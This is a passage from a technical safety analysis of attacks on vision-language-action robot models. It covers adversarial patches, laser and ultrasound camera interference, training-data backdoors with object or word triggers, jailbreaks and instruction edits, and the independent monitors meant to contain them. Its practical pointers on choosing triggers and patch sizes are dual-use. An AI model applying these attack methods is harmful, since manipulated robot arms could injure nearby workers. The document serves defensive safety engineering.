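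The "black-box" attack in this experiment still requires extensive access to the model. At the standard setting, each patch took 204,800 queries. At OpenVLA's speed of six cycles a second, an attacker would need more than nine hours to feed edited images into the model and record its responses. A supplier who sees only the cartons leaving the warehouse couldn't do this without buying the same robot or finding an unprotected interface to it.

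Patch size is a weaker obstacle. With full access to OpenVLA, Han and colleagues made it fail 77% of the time on the Spatial tasks with a patch covering 2% of the image, and 99% of the time with one covering 5%. If the overhead camera at the packing cell sees one square metre of table, an ordinary 10 by 15 centimetre shipping label covers 1.5% of the image. A 14-centimetre square label would cover about 2% and wouldn't look out of place on a carton.

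### Printed patterns in front of real arms

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test on a real arm. The attacker sees only the beginning of a task and must then choose one fixed pattern. The pattern is optimized to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the hand's path into sharp curves. The attacker can't change the model but needs some of its internal signals, so the attack falls between full access and black-box access.

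In simulation, an attacker who saw the first 30 images, about five seconds at OpenVLA's speed, made OpenVLA fail in 81% of runs on average, compared with 59% after seeing only ten. This limit on what the attacker sees would matter little at the packing cell, because the robot repeats similar work all day and anyone who watches one carton learns roughly what the next will look like.

For the physical test, the team printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it on a rigid support facing the overhead camera. Han and colleagues also tested a printed patch, using a Franka arm that had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm completed the task without the patch. With the patch in view, it went to the target action and stayed still. It resumed work when someone removed the patch and stopped again when the patch was put back.

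| Study | Robot and model | Trials | Success without the pattern | Success with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | UR10e, OpenVLA | 100 across three tasks | Not in the main results | Under 57% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | ROKAE arm, OpenVLA, bottle into pot | 50 per condition | 72% | 12% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | ROKAE arm, OpenVLA, toy tiger between bowls | 50 per condition | 58% | 8% |
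| Yang and colleagues | Two-armed Aloha, π0 | Five tasks, number of trials not stated | 60% | 28% |
| Yang and colleagues | Two-armed Aloha, RDT | Five tasks, number of trials not stated | 43% | 18% |
| Han and colleagues | Franka, one task | Number of trials not stated | Completed the task | Stood still |

The drops on the ROKAE arm are too large to be due to chance. With 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the bottle task runs from about 58% to 83% without the patch and from 6% to 24% with it. The other task shows a similar gap. The team didn't test an ordinary printed picture of the same size, so we don't know how much of the drop came from simple distraction. But a harmless picture would have to be far more disruptive than the one in DURA's simulation to explain a fall from 72% to 12%.

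The UR10e result is much harder to interpret. Wang, Liu and colleagues report a physical attack success rate of more than 43%, but OpenVLA failed in 28% and 42% of the ROKAE trials with no patch. Without a baseline for the UR10e tasks, the 43% could reflect a strong attack or the robot's usual failure rate.

Lu and colleagues also tried their patch on a physical robot. The robot failed every attempt, even with the patch in different positions, but they describe only three qualitative trials. Yang and colleagues report a "transfer rate" of 81% to 82% for the ball. This is the share of the simulated drop in performance that remained on the real robot, so it doesn't mean that four out of five real attacks succeeded.

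A pattern can thus still work after it is printed, lit and viewed through a real lens. None of these tests reproduced the conditions of a carton label, which may be creased, tilted or half hidden by the worker's arm.

### Interference with the camera and adversarial training

An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself, without changing the scene. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied six ways of doing this, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound. A laser can saturate the sensor or add coloured stripes to the picture. Electromagnetic signals can corrupt the data on its way from the sensor, so that lines go missing or parts of different frames end up in one image. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor in an image stabiliser, which then blurs the picture by correcting for camera movement that didn't happen.

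Tests in LIBERO reproduced the effects at three strengths on four models. OpenVLA, which uses one camera, was the most fragile, and strong laser light or ultrasound reduced its success rate to zero in every set of tasks. π0, which uses several cameras, was much less affected. Later tests used real equipment against a two-camera Franka arm that had to pick up and place a block, with ten trials per condition.

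| Interference | π0 in simulation, strong setting, range over the four task sets | π0 on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% to 99% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 24% to 78% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected light | 77% to 98% | 1 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 81% to 99% | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 45% to 95% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 40% to 96% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 31% to 83% | 1 of 10 |

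The simulated and physical results clearly differ for π0, although Lu, Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly aligned. π0 tolerated projected light in most simulated runs but failed nine times out of ten in front of a real projector. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since a model that fails all ten might still succeed a quarter of the time. The gap arose possibly because the researchers had adapted the model to the real arm with only an hour of recorded data. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer that relied on the simulation would have overestimated the robot's resistance to projected light.

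Some of this interference is easier to detect than a patch, which can look like a strange label on a carton in an otherwise normal image. A white, torn or heavily blurred image looks like a camera fault, and software could stop the arm when one appears.

*Phantom Menace* also reports one of the few tests of adversarial training on VLA models. The researchers retrained all four models on data with simulated interference in 30% of the examples. Retraining lowered OpenVLA's success rate on undisturbed images by about three percentage points, and the other models' rates by less on average. Under medium ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success in the Object tasks rose from 0% to 67%. Under medium truncation, it rose only from 0.6% to 3.4% in the Object tasks and stayed at zero in the Long tasks. Under projected light, success in the Long tasks fell from 14% to 12%.

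The method is milder than the usual adversarial training, in which developers keep searching for new attacks on the current version of the model. Here the researchers retrained the models on six known types of disturbance and tested them in simulation on the same types. The gains therefore don't show how the models would respond to a new kind of interference or an optimised patch. Lu and colleagues consider full adversarial training of large VLA models impractical because it needs enormous amounts of interaction data and computing power and can substantially reduce performance.

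Simple ways of cleaning the image haven't stopped these attacks either. Wang, Han and colleagues compressed or blurred the patched images before the model processed them, and the average failure rate fell only from 81% to 79% and 80%. Han and colleagues applied much stronger compression, but DURA still caused failure in 90% of OpenVLA runs and all π0-FAST runs. A patch covers many pixels with large-scale structure, so a filter that removes fine detail leaves most of the patch intact.

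Even the best of these gains would fall far short of what a safety case needs. A model that succeeds in 67% of disturbed runs still fails in a third of them, which is no basis for claiming PL d. Adversarial training can make the packing arm more useful and reduce how often its protective systems have to act, but it can't replace them.

### What an attack success rate measures

In most VLA studies, the attack success rate is the share of runs in which the robot fails its task. Han and colleagues define it this way for DURA. By that definition, the rate against OpenVLA is 23.5% with no attack and 39.5% with an ordinary picture on the table.

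A fairer measure asks how many runs the optimisation itself spoiled. Let $f_0$ be the failure rate with an ordinary picture and $f_1$ the rate with the adversarial pattern. If the pattern never rescues a run that the ordinary picture would have spoiled, the share of otherwise successful runs that it turns into failures is

$$e = \frac{f_1 - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

Applied to DURA's simulated results, the formula gives the following figures.

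| Pattern in view | OpenVLA: failed runs | OpenVLA: $e$ | π0-FAST: failed runs | π0-FAST: $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | – | 14.5% | – |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Transferable patch of Lu and colleagues | Not tested | – | 26.0% | 7% |
| Older targeted attack, queries only | 42.3% | 5% | 31.3% | 13% |
| DURA, queries only | 86.0% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| DURA, full access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

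The correction hardly changes the results for the strongest attacks but almost eliminates the effect of the weak ones. An ordinary picture does nearly as well as an attack with a 42% success rate. If any unfamiliar image on the table can raise OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points, the packing cell has a reliability problem even when its suppliers are honest.

Task failure is also a poor measure of danger. A run fails if the arm leaves a jar in the carton or works too slowly to finish in time, even though neither puts anyone at risk. A run counts as a success if the arm swings past the worker's face and then fills the tray correctly. The previous section's formula requires the number of hazardous actions per hour, which the attack success rate doesn't provide. A cell that opens 20 cartons an hour and fails on every one might produce no hazardous actions, or several per carton.

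Some studies also measure movement, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs. Yang and colleagues compared the robot hand's path with and without the patterned ball. For π0 on a clear table, the average gap between the paths was 24% of the distance from the start to the end of the normal path. If those points are 50 centimetres apart, the gap is 12 centimetres, easily enough to reach a person's hand resting beside the tray. But π0's flow matching produces somewhat different paths even when nothing has changed, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is ordinary variation. Pan and colleagues measured how far the commanded movements shifted and warn against treating the result as a measure of physical harm.

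Lu, Chen and colleagues saw interference make the real Franka arm open its gripper and drop objects, collide with its surroundings, pick up the wrong object and move erratically. These are recognisable hazards, but the researchers give examples, not frequencies. None of these studies recorded contact forces on a person or how often the arm would have entered a space occupied by someone.

The attacks in *ANNIE* (2025) aim to cause safety violations. The study grades these violations by physical limits such as the distance between robot and person, the robot's speed and collisions, drawing on ISO standards for people who work near robots. The attacks succeeded more than half the time in every grade. This is the strongest sign that an attacker can deliberately make a robot dangerous rather than just make it fail. A violation doesn't necessarily injure anyone, though, and an independent monitor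 can measure distance and speed without relying on the model.

### When a frozen arm is dangerous

Several attacks are designed to stop the arm from moving. *FreezeVLA* (2025) computes images that do this, using full access to the model. In Han and colleagues' comparison, it has an average success rate of 95.4% against OpenVLA in LIBERO. They also measured how consistently DURA produces the action the attacker chose. OpenVLA's output matched that action in 82% of time steps when the attacker had full access to the model, and in 67% when the attacker could only query it. Without an attack, the output matched in 25% of time steps, since a working robot often pauses or moves in the chosen direction anyway.

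Standstill is the usual safe state in functional safety, and a frozen arm at the packing cell would often cause no harm beyond lost production time. The exceptions are the cases identified in the hazard analysis, such as an arm that stops while pressing on a hand.

The greater danger may come after the arm freezes, because the motors still have power and the next image can set it moving again. A standstill is a safe state only if something other than the model maintains it. The Franka arm resumed work as soon as the patch left its view. A worker who sees a motionless arm will probably assume it is stuck and reach in to take away the carton. If the patch is on that carton, removing the carton restarts the arm while the worker's hands are within its reach.

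Safety engineers treat unexpected start-up as a separate hazard. A frozen policy doesn't trigger the standstill check for a category 2 stop, because the safety controller registers the arm as working normally but not moving. The manufacturer could have the controller treat an unexplained pause of several seconds as a stop and require the worker to press a button before the arm moves again. This rule requires no information about patches and would also cover ordinary software hangs.

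### How far the results apply to the newest models

Most of these experiments use OpenVLA, which dates from 2024 and is weak by current standards. The newest model tested is π0.5, which Pan and colleagues attacked only digitally and with full access to the model. None of the experiments includes π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2.5, so any conclusion about those models depends on which features of the older models affected the results.

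Better performance alone doesn't seem to make a model resistant to these attacks. The improved version of OpenVLA succeeded in more than 98% of undisturbed runs but in fewer than 6% with Lu and colleagues' patch. Additional cameras help more. When only one of three cameras could see the patterned ball, the drop in π0's success on a clear table shrank from 40 percentage points to 19. That gain is worthwhile, but it depends on the attacker reaching only one view. The packing arm's overhead and wrist cameras might both see a label on top of a carton.

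The attacker's access to the model probably matters more than the model's age. The weak transfer from OpenVLA to π0 suggests that a patch computed on an old public model would do little to Gemini Robotics 2.5. A company that fine-tunes a public model is more vulnerable, as the results for OpenVLA's close relatives show. Designs such as ScaleVLA, which leave the backbone unchanged, could also be vulnerable if that backbone is public, since an attack on visual features might not require access to the trained action head.

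π0.7's visual memory could help it ignore a pattern that appears suddenly, or could preserve the effect after the pattern has gone. Only tests on the model itself can settle this, and each update would call for new ones.

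## Experiments with hidden triggers and altered instructions

An attacker can sometimes manipulate a robot without computing a pattern against the finished model. Someone who can tamper with the model's training can make the robot work normally until a particular object comes into view, and someone with access to the robot's instructions can change their wording. Both approaches have worked in simulation. The first is especially difficult for safety engineers because they can find the problem in testing only if the triggering object is in view.

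### Backdoors with everyday objects as triggers

A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A VLA model is trained to imitate demonstrations, so it learns whatever links they contain between images and movements. Suppose most demonstrations show the arm putting a can of soup into a basket, but a few show it doing something else whenever a certain box is on the table. The model can learn both rules and behave normally when the box is absent.

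In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who controls training, such as a company hired to train the model. They changed how the model processes images so that a trigger produces internal features unlike those of any normal scene. They trained the rest of the model only on clean data, so it never learned to handle such features. When the trigger is in view, the arm starts on its usual path and then drifts away.

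*BadVLA* used a red mug as one trigger. In the LIBERO simulator, the poisoned OpenVLA succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs without the mug, depending on the set of tasks, and in 0% to 5% with it. *BadVLA* also tested an unpoisoned model with the same mug in view, a control that many patch experiments lack. That model succeeded in 93% to 97% of runs, so distraction by the mug does not explain the poisoned model's failures.

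Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assumed a much less powerful attacker in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. The attacker could only contribute demonstrations to a dataset that somebody else used for training. Their attack, GoBA, used a box with a toxic warning label as the trigger, and the planted task was to pick up the box and put it on the right side of the table. Altered demonstrations made up 10% of the data.

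Without the box in view, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones, and the poisoned OpenVLA did slightly better. With the box in view, π0, the more capable model, failed its assigned task every time and completed the attacker's task in 97% of runs on average. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in only 58% of runs, and in most of the others it tried and failed.

The attack also worked with far less altered data. With 2% of the demonstrations altered, or one per task, OpenVLA completed the planted task in 66.5% of runs. With 1%, only half of the tasks had an altered demonstration, and the trigger worked only in those. The number of altered demonstrations per task may therefore matter more than their share of the dataset, although these tests used only about 500 clean demonstrations for each set of tasks.

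GoBA's planted tasks were mostly harmless in themselves. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, lists attacking a user as an example of what GoBA can make a robot do, but in the experiments the arm moved objects in a simulator. In one experiment, with a knife as the trigger object, the arm completed the planted task in 26% of runs and tried in another 59%. A similar backdoor could make the packing arm pick up a forgotten box cutter and set it down beside the worker without exceeding any speed or force limit.

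Real objects are less dependable triggers than these figures suggest. *BEAT*, a study of backdoors in robots run by vision-language models, notes that objects look different from different angles and in different light, which makes them hard to implant as triggers. In GoBA, a model trained with one size of biscuit packet as its trigger usually ignored the same packet in another size. An attacker can avoid these problems by using a particular state of the robot as the trigger, as in *State Backdoor* (2026).

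### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Like most companies, the packing company would probably train a downloaded model further on its own data, in this case its cartons, and this might overwrite a backdoor. The evidence on this conflicts. When Zhou, Tie and colleagues retrained their poisoned models on other LIBERO tasks, the average attack success rate stayed between 91% and 98%. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, repeated the attack in their own set-up and found that its success rate fell to 32% on OpenVLA and 45% on π0.5 after clean training.

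Both teams use a stricter measure than the share of failed runs:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left\{1,\ \left(1-\frac{s_T}{b_T}\right)\frac{s_0}{b_0}\right\}$$

Here $s$ is the poisoned model's success rate and $b$ is the clean model's, with the trigger ($T$) or without it ($0$). The attack scores well only if the trigger makes the model fail the task and the model otherwise performs normally.

The two results may differ because the teams planted the backdoor at different stages or retrained different parts of the model. The disagreement matters less because Zhou, Wei and colleagues then developed INFUSE, a method designed to make a backdoor survive by placing it in parts of the network that ordinary further training barely changes. The table gives success rates for the three attacks, with ranges across sets of tasks.

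| Attack and model | Clean model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, OpenVLA, mug | 97% to 98% | 95% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| BadVLA, SpatialVLA | 70% to 80% | 70% | 0% |
| GoBA, OpenVLA | 54% to 88% | 59% to 93% | 1% to 3% |
| GoBA, π0 | 85% to 99% | 87% to 99% | 0% |
| INFUSE, OpenVLA, after clean training | 95% to 98% | 92% to 98% | 0% to 5% |
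| INFUSE, π0.5, after clean training | 92% to 99% | 89% to 92% | 0% to 21% |
| INFUSE, OpenVLA on a real Franka arm, after clean training | 18% to 46% | 18% to 44% | 2% to 8% |

The reported attack success rate of 80% overstates the attack's effect on the real arm. The clean model succeeded in only 29% of runs on average, so the trigger turned an unreliable robot into one that almost always failed. The simulated results are much clearer, and they are enough to show that a buyer can't count on further training to remove a trigger from a model.

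### Safety validation when nobody knows the trigger

If a share $r$ of test scenes contains the trigger, the chance that $n$ independent scenes include it at least once is $1-(1-r)^n$. If $r$ is zero, the chance is zero for any $n$. The 3 million failure-free hours calculated earlier for PL d would cover 60 million cartons at the packing cells, but would provide no evidence of how the robot responds to a label that appeared on none of them.

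An ordinary mug used as a trigger would probably turn up during a long trial. A sensible attacker would therefore choose something unlikely to appear by chance but easy to supply, such as a particular printed design. Even if the trigger did appear once, staff might not notice anything unusual, because a BadVLA-type backdoor makes the arm miss its target, as vision-language-action robots often do anyway.

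Comparing two models doesn't solve the problem if both learned from the same data, because poisoned data could lead both to choose the same wrong movement. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns about shared training data in its advice on back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two versions of a system and compare their answers. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of the report, versions that share a source of training data are likely to leave gaps in the coverage of hazards.

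Evidence that a model has no backdoor therefore has to come largely from how it was developed. Anyone who can alter the training data can in effect alter the model's specification. The committee's guidance, which is not binding, advises developers to make sure that training and test data are free of malicious changes, and to review the credibility of the data's sources and collection methods. It also recommends analysing the development process as a whole, because tests of learned models are never complete.

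IEC 61508 has binding rules for existing software that a manufacturer wants to reuse in a safety function. The 2010 edition allows three kinds of justification: the software was developed under the standard, it has a sufficient record of use, or the manufacturer assesses its development afterwards. None of these fits a downloaded VLA model well. Nobody developed it under IEC 61508, its record of use can't rule out a trigger that never appeared, and a later assessment would need training records that the manufacturer may not be able to get. The rules also don't cover a VLA model that stays in the ordinary control system, as it does in the packing cell.

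The company could still ask for similar evidence in its contracts by requiring suppliers to record who made each demonstration, keep the original video, restrict who can change the dataset and sign each release of the weights. A signature alone would not show that the training was clean. The company could manage all of this for its own few hundred carton demonstrations, but it has little hope of doing so for the 970,000 demonstrations used to train OpenVLA, which came from many sources.

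Automatic filters could reduce the work of reviewing demonstrations. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues used a simple clustering method to separate clean from altered demonstrations by where the arm ended up. The separation was perfect when the planted task ended in a new place. But the method apparently caught none of the altered demonstrations in which the arm picked up the wrong object and put it in the usual basket, though a reviewer watching the video would have seen the wrong object at once. Its accuracy of 82.5% in that case is what it would have scored by accepting everything.

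Developers can also look for signs of a backdoor while the robot works. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns what a model's internal signals look like in normal operation and raises an alarm when they change. On tasks it had not seen, it caught every BadVLA run and 83% of GoBA runs, but it also raised false alarms in 8.6% of the clean runs in the GoBA test. At 20 cartons an hour, that rate would produce almost two false alarms an hour. In a smaller test on a real robot arm, it caught all the GoBA runs without a false alarm.

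In the same study, a repair method restored a poisoned model's success rate with the trigger present to between 92% and 96%. But the method uses pairs of scenes with and without the trigger, so somebody has to discover the trigger first. Control of data and suppliers remains the main defence against unknown triggers. A failure of that control could affect many sites at once because, as Feng and colleagues describe, shared datasets and update systems connect whole fleets of robots to the same models.

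### Changes to the wording of instructions

The first attacks through language targeted robots that use a language model as a planner. A jailbreak is wording that gets such a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In 2024, Robey and colleagues (RoboPAIR) and Zhang and colleagues (BadRobot) showed that jailbreaks can carry over from chatbots to robots, where they cause physical actions.

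Those demonstrations apply most directly to designs that pair a VLA model with a separate reasoning model, because the reasoning model can refuse a request before the robot moves. OpenVLA has no separate step for refusing requests and outputs a movement for any instruction it receives. Filtering out harmful requests would also miss many dangers, since, as Feng and colleagues point out, an instruction without harmful language can still cause a hazardous movement in the wrong surroundings.

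Later work has therefore moved from forbidden requests to ordinary ones with small changes. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used trial and error to train a small language model to edit robot instructions. The model could change letters, replace words or add clauses, up to a limit of 200 characters. It was trained against π0.5 in simulation, then used to attack six VLA models on tasks not included in its training. It needed only the results of its attempts, not access to the target models' weights. A separate version was used for each of three aims.

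| Aim of the edits | Without edits | With edits | Average size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task fail (success rate) | 93.9% | 73.3% | 13 characters |
| Make the robot take longer (steps per run) | 184 | 282 | 122 characters |
| Cause more constraint violations (per run) | 618 | 823 | 64 characters |

Nearly all of the six models lost between 15 and 25 percentage points of success, and the two that reason before acting were no more resistant than the others. The drop depended much more on the tasks than on the model. Success fell from 100% to 51% in the Goal set, where only the instruction varies, and by about nine points in the Spatial and Object sets. A model that can guess the task from the objects on the table probably relies less on the wording.

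Part of the drop may come from robots correctly following altered instructions. The attacker was allowed to replace words and swap attributes, which can change what the instruction asks for. If it changes "plate" to "bowl" and the robot picks up the bowl, the robot has failed the original task but obeyed its instruction. Wu and colleagues compared their attacker with an untrained GPT-5 mini, which did almost as well, but not with harmless rewording, so it is unclear how much of the drop an ordinary paraphrase or typing error would have caused.

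The constraint violations are closer to a safety measure, since they include collisions, excessive force and movements beyond the joints' limits. But the robots had 618 violations per run without any attack, or more than three per simulation step, so most can't have been serious. The increase of a third shows that wording can make the motion rougher, but not how often dangerous events occur.

At the packing cell, altered instructions are easier to prevent than an adversarial patch. A carton supplier can't edit the robot's instructions without breaking into the company's software, which the access controls in IEC 62443 are designed to prevent. The cell also needs only one instruction, so the company could store the tested sentence and have the software reject any other. The robot would then lose some of the flexibility that makes a VLA model attractive.

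### Where image and language attacks meet

A fixed instruction doesn't help if its wording is already part of a backdoor. *TrapVLA* (2026) uses phrases added to the instruction as triggers, each tied to a particular kind of failure. DropVLA, one of the attacks used to test *TMT*, makes the gripper open when the word "carefully" appears together with a red dot in the image.

A packing company might well include "carefully" in its standing instruction, leaving the red dot as the only missing part of the trigger. The experiment added the dot digitally, but a supplier could print one on a carton, and the robot could then drop its load, as in the hazard analysis. Engineers would miss this combination if they tested unusual images with only one instruction and unusual instructions with only ordinary images. The detector caught 74% of DropVLA runs on new tasks, but its alarm came on average almost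 six model queries after the trigger, which may be too late to stop a gripper from opening.

Text in the scene is another possible route of attack, since many vision-language models of the kind used in VLA robots can read. A carton printed with "put the knife on the left" might influence the robot as if the worker had said it. Security specialists call it prompt injection when a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. Lu and colleagues' patch, which resembled words such as "open" in the model's internal representation, shows that an image can interfere with the model's handling of language. But the patch was a computed pattern, and neither the backdoor experiments nor SABER tested plain printed sentences.

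Image resolution limits the danger for older models. If OpenVLA's 224 pixels span one metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres, so letters would have to be roughly three centimetres tall to be legible. Smaller print could be legible through a wrist camera close to the carton, or to a reasoning model that receives sharper images. Testers can invent printed commands themselves, unlike secret triggers, so the company could put a few hundred on cartons during validation and check whether the arm follows any of them.

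## Whether independent monitors can contain a manipulated policy

If nobody can assign an integrity level to a VLA model, the manufacturer can leave the model unrated and assign the level to a separate, simpler monitor that limits or stops the arm. This is the main proposal for fitting learned policies into existing standards. It protects well against blows and crushing as long as the monitor has its own sensors and electronics. Most of the safety filters researchers have built for VLA models since 2025 don't meet this condition, because they depend on the same kind of camera images as the policy, and often on the same camera.

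### Three ways to supervise a learned policy

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, describes three architectures: switching to a back-up controller, confining the model's outputs to a safe envelope, and combining several redundant models. A designer may use these alone or together.

A back-up controller works without AI and may do the job less well than the model, or only cut the power. At the packing cell, it would be the braked stop. Deciding when to switch is harder than building the back-up. A monitor can check for camera images unlike the training data, but the committee doubts that simple boundaries on the input will find them, and adversarial perturbations make the check harder. The monitor also can't rely on the model's own confidence, since networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Checking the output is easier. A speed monitor, for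 example, compares the arm's speed with a limit and doesn't use the camera images.

The monitor also has to switch to the back-up before the gripper enters a forbidden space, because the arm has momentum and cannot stop instantly. The committee therefore asks designers to ensure that the back-up can reach a safe state from wherever it takes over.

With a safe envelope, the model stays in control but conventional software restricts what it can do. The committee calls this a "safety cage". It warns that a fixed limit on the command doesn't usually suit a machine with inertia, because the machine responds with a delay. It recommends barrier functions instead, which take the machine's current state into account.

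Redundant models can outvote one that makes an error. Voting helps little against a sticker that appears in every model's input, so the committee recommends using separate teams, training data, hardware and sensors. Voting also suits a classifier better than a VLA model. If one model steers left around a carton and another steers right, both may be correct, but averaging their outputs would send the robot into the carton. Redundancy is therefore more useful in the protective system than in the policy.

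### How a barrier function slows the arm

A control barrier function, written $h$, measures how far a machine is from danger. The machine is safe as long as $h$ is zero or more. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but no faster than $\alpha$ times its current size, so the arm has to slow down as it approaches the limit.

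Suppose the gripper moves straight towards a person who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.2 metres away. At distance $d$, the margin is $h = d - 0.2$. If the gripper moves at speed $v$, the margin shrinks at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha(d - 0.2)$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the speed limits are as follows.

| Distance to the person | Safety margin $h$ | Highest permitted speed |
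|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

If the VLA model commands 1.5 m/s at a distance of 0.7 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 1.0 m/s, the closest permitted command. It passes a command of 0.8 m/s unchanged. An arm that always moves at the limit has a margin of $h_0 e^{-2t}$ after $t$ seconds, which shrinks but never reaches zero.

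The arm must be able to brake as hard as the rule requires. Along the limit it decelerates at $\alpha v$, which is 4 m/s² when $\alpha = 2$ and the arm is moving at 2 m/s. A larger $\alpha$ lets the arm stay fast for longer but requires harder braking. With $\alpha = 10$, it would have to decelerate at 20 m/s² at the same speed.

A moving person changes the result much more. If the person walks towards the arm at speed $w$, the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h - w$. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and $\alpha = 2$, the arm must stop by the time the person is one metre away. If they come closer, it has to retreat, and a fixed arm soon runs out of room.

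The guarantee also depends on an accurate distance measurement. If the sensor reports 0.7 metres when the person is 0.3 metres away, the filter permits 1.0 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, and the error can't be detected from the filter's calculations.

### Safety-rated sensors and the separation distance

Safety engineers have long bought sensors with a stated failure rate to serve as independent monitors. Besides light curtains, they use laser scanners, which sweep a beam across the floor and calculate distances from the returning light. Both send a stop signal to a safety controller, which brakes the arm and cuts the power.

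The sensor has to trigger early enough for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. Many engineers know the formula for the required distance as $S = KT + C$. The current edition of ISO 13855, from 2024, calls the result the separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

$$S = K T + D_{DS} + Z$$

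$K$ is the speed at which the person approaches. Engineers use 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s, the speed of a hand or arm, for distances of up to 500 mm. $T$ is the time from detection to standstill. $D_{DS}$, which replaces the old allowance $C$, is the distance a person can reach past the sensor before it reacts. $Z$ covers measurement error and similar uncertainties.

A floor scanner at the packing cell detects legs, and a person can lean over its field. Leuze's *Parallel approach*, a calculation aid from a sensor maker, puts $D_{DS}$ at a fixed 1,200 millimetres for this reason. With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and an assumed 100 millimetres for $Z$, the distance is

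$$S = 1600 \times 0.3 + 1200 + 100 = 1780 \text{ mm}$$

The separation distance starts at the edge of the space the robot can reach. A UR5 reaches 850 millimetres, so the scanner has to stop it when somebody comes within about 2.6 metres of its base, or further out if the gripper or load extends its reach. Halving the stopping time would shorten the separation distance by only 240 millimetres, because two thirds of it allows for the person's outstretched arm.

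A sensor that can detect thinner parts of the body allows a shorter safety distance. *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), calculates this distance for a robot with a three-dimensional sensor above it, also with a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. If the sensor reliably detects objects 70 millimetres thick, the distance is 1,450 millimetres. If it reliably detects objects 55 millimetres thick, it can detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can pass undetected, and the distance falls to 973 millimetres.

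Even a 973-millimetre zone would repeatedly stop the arm because a worker shares the table, so the cell also needs a safety function that lets the arm move near people.

Speed and separation control is one such function. It keeps the required distance by changing the arm's speed or path as the person moves. That distance includes how far the arm travels before it stops. An arm that moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.2 seconds travels 200 millimetres. Pilz's formula also includes acceleration during the reaction time. For a VLA arm, the designer should enter the highest acceleration the drives allow, because a manipulated model might command it at the worst moment. In Controls Drives Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), Markus Erdorf, a safety consultant at Leuze, describes such adjustable distances as a provision for the future.

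When a person and a robot share a table, force limits are the last protection. Sensors in the joints detect contact, and the safety controller stops the arm before it presses too hard. According to Feng and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A force limit acts only after contact, so a speed limit has to keep the first impact harmless. A 10 kg mass carries 5 joules at 1 m/s but only about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s.

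An adversarial patch aimed at the policy's camera doesn't affect the independent monitors. The scanner measures the return of its own light, the joint sensors measure the arm's position and torque, and the safety controller compares these measurements with fixed limits. The attacker may cause the worst movement the arm can make within those limits, but can't change the limits or the brakes.

The distance calculation in ISO 13855 doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall towards a machine, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 or over. A worker who trips over a carton may reach the arm sooner than calculated.

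### When the policy and the monitor fail together

A monitor can easily lose its independence because sharing parts with the policy saves money. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of robots that predict the consequences of their actions, warns that a filter can repeat the planner's error if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure.

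A company might use the packing arm's overhead camera for both the VLA model and a network that detects hands. A laser that blinds the camera would then disable both. An adversarial patch computed against the VLA model might leave the hand detector working, but this would have to be tested. A separate camera for the detector would help against the laser, but not necessarily against the patch, which both cameras may see.

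If the VLA model and the hand detector share a graphics processor, a heavy load from the model can delay the detector, and a crash stops both programs. Each 100 milliseconds of delay adds 160 millimetres to the separation distance. A shared power supply is less dangerous when loss of power also stops the arm, but a brief voltage dip could disturb both computers without stopping the arm.

Shared training is the hardest link between a monitor and a policy to detect. Two networks from different suppliers may use the same public vision encoder, and Lu and colleagues found that visual features overlap considerably even between different VLA models. The hand detector and the policy could then misread the same label despite running on separate hardware.

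Engineers allow for shared causes with a factor $\beta$, the share of a channel's failures that affect both channels at once. If each channel misses a person with probability $p$, both miss the person with a probability of roughly

$$P \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

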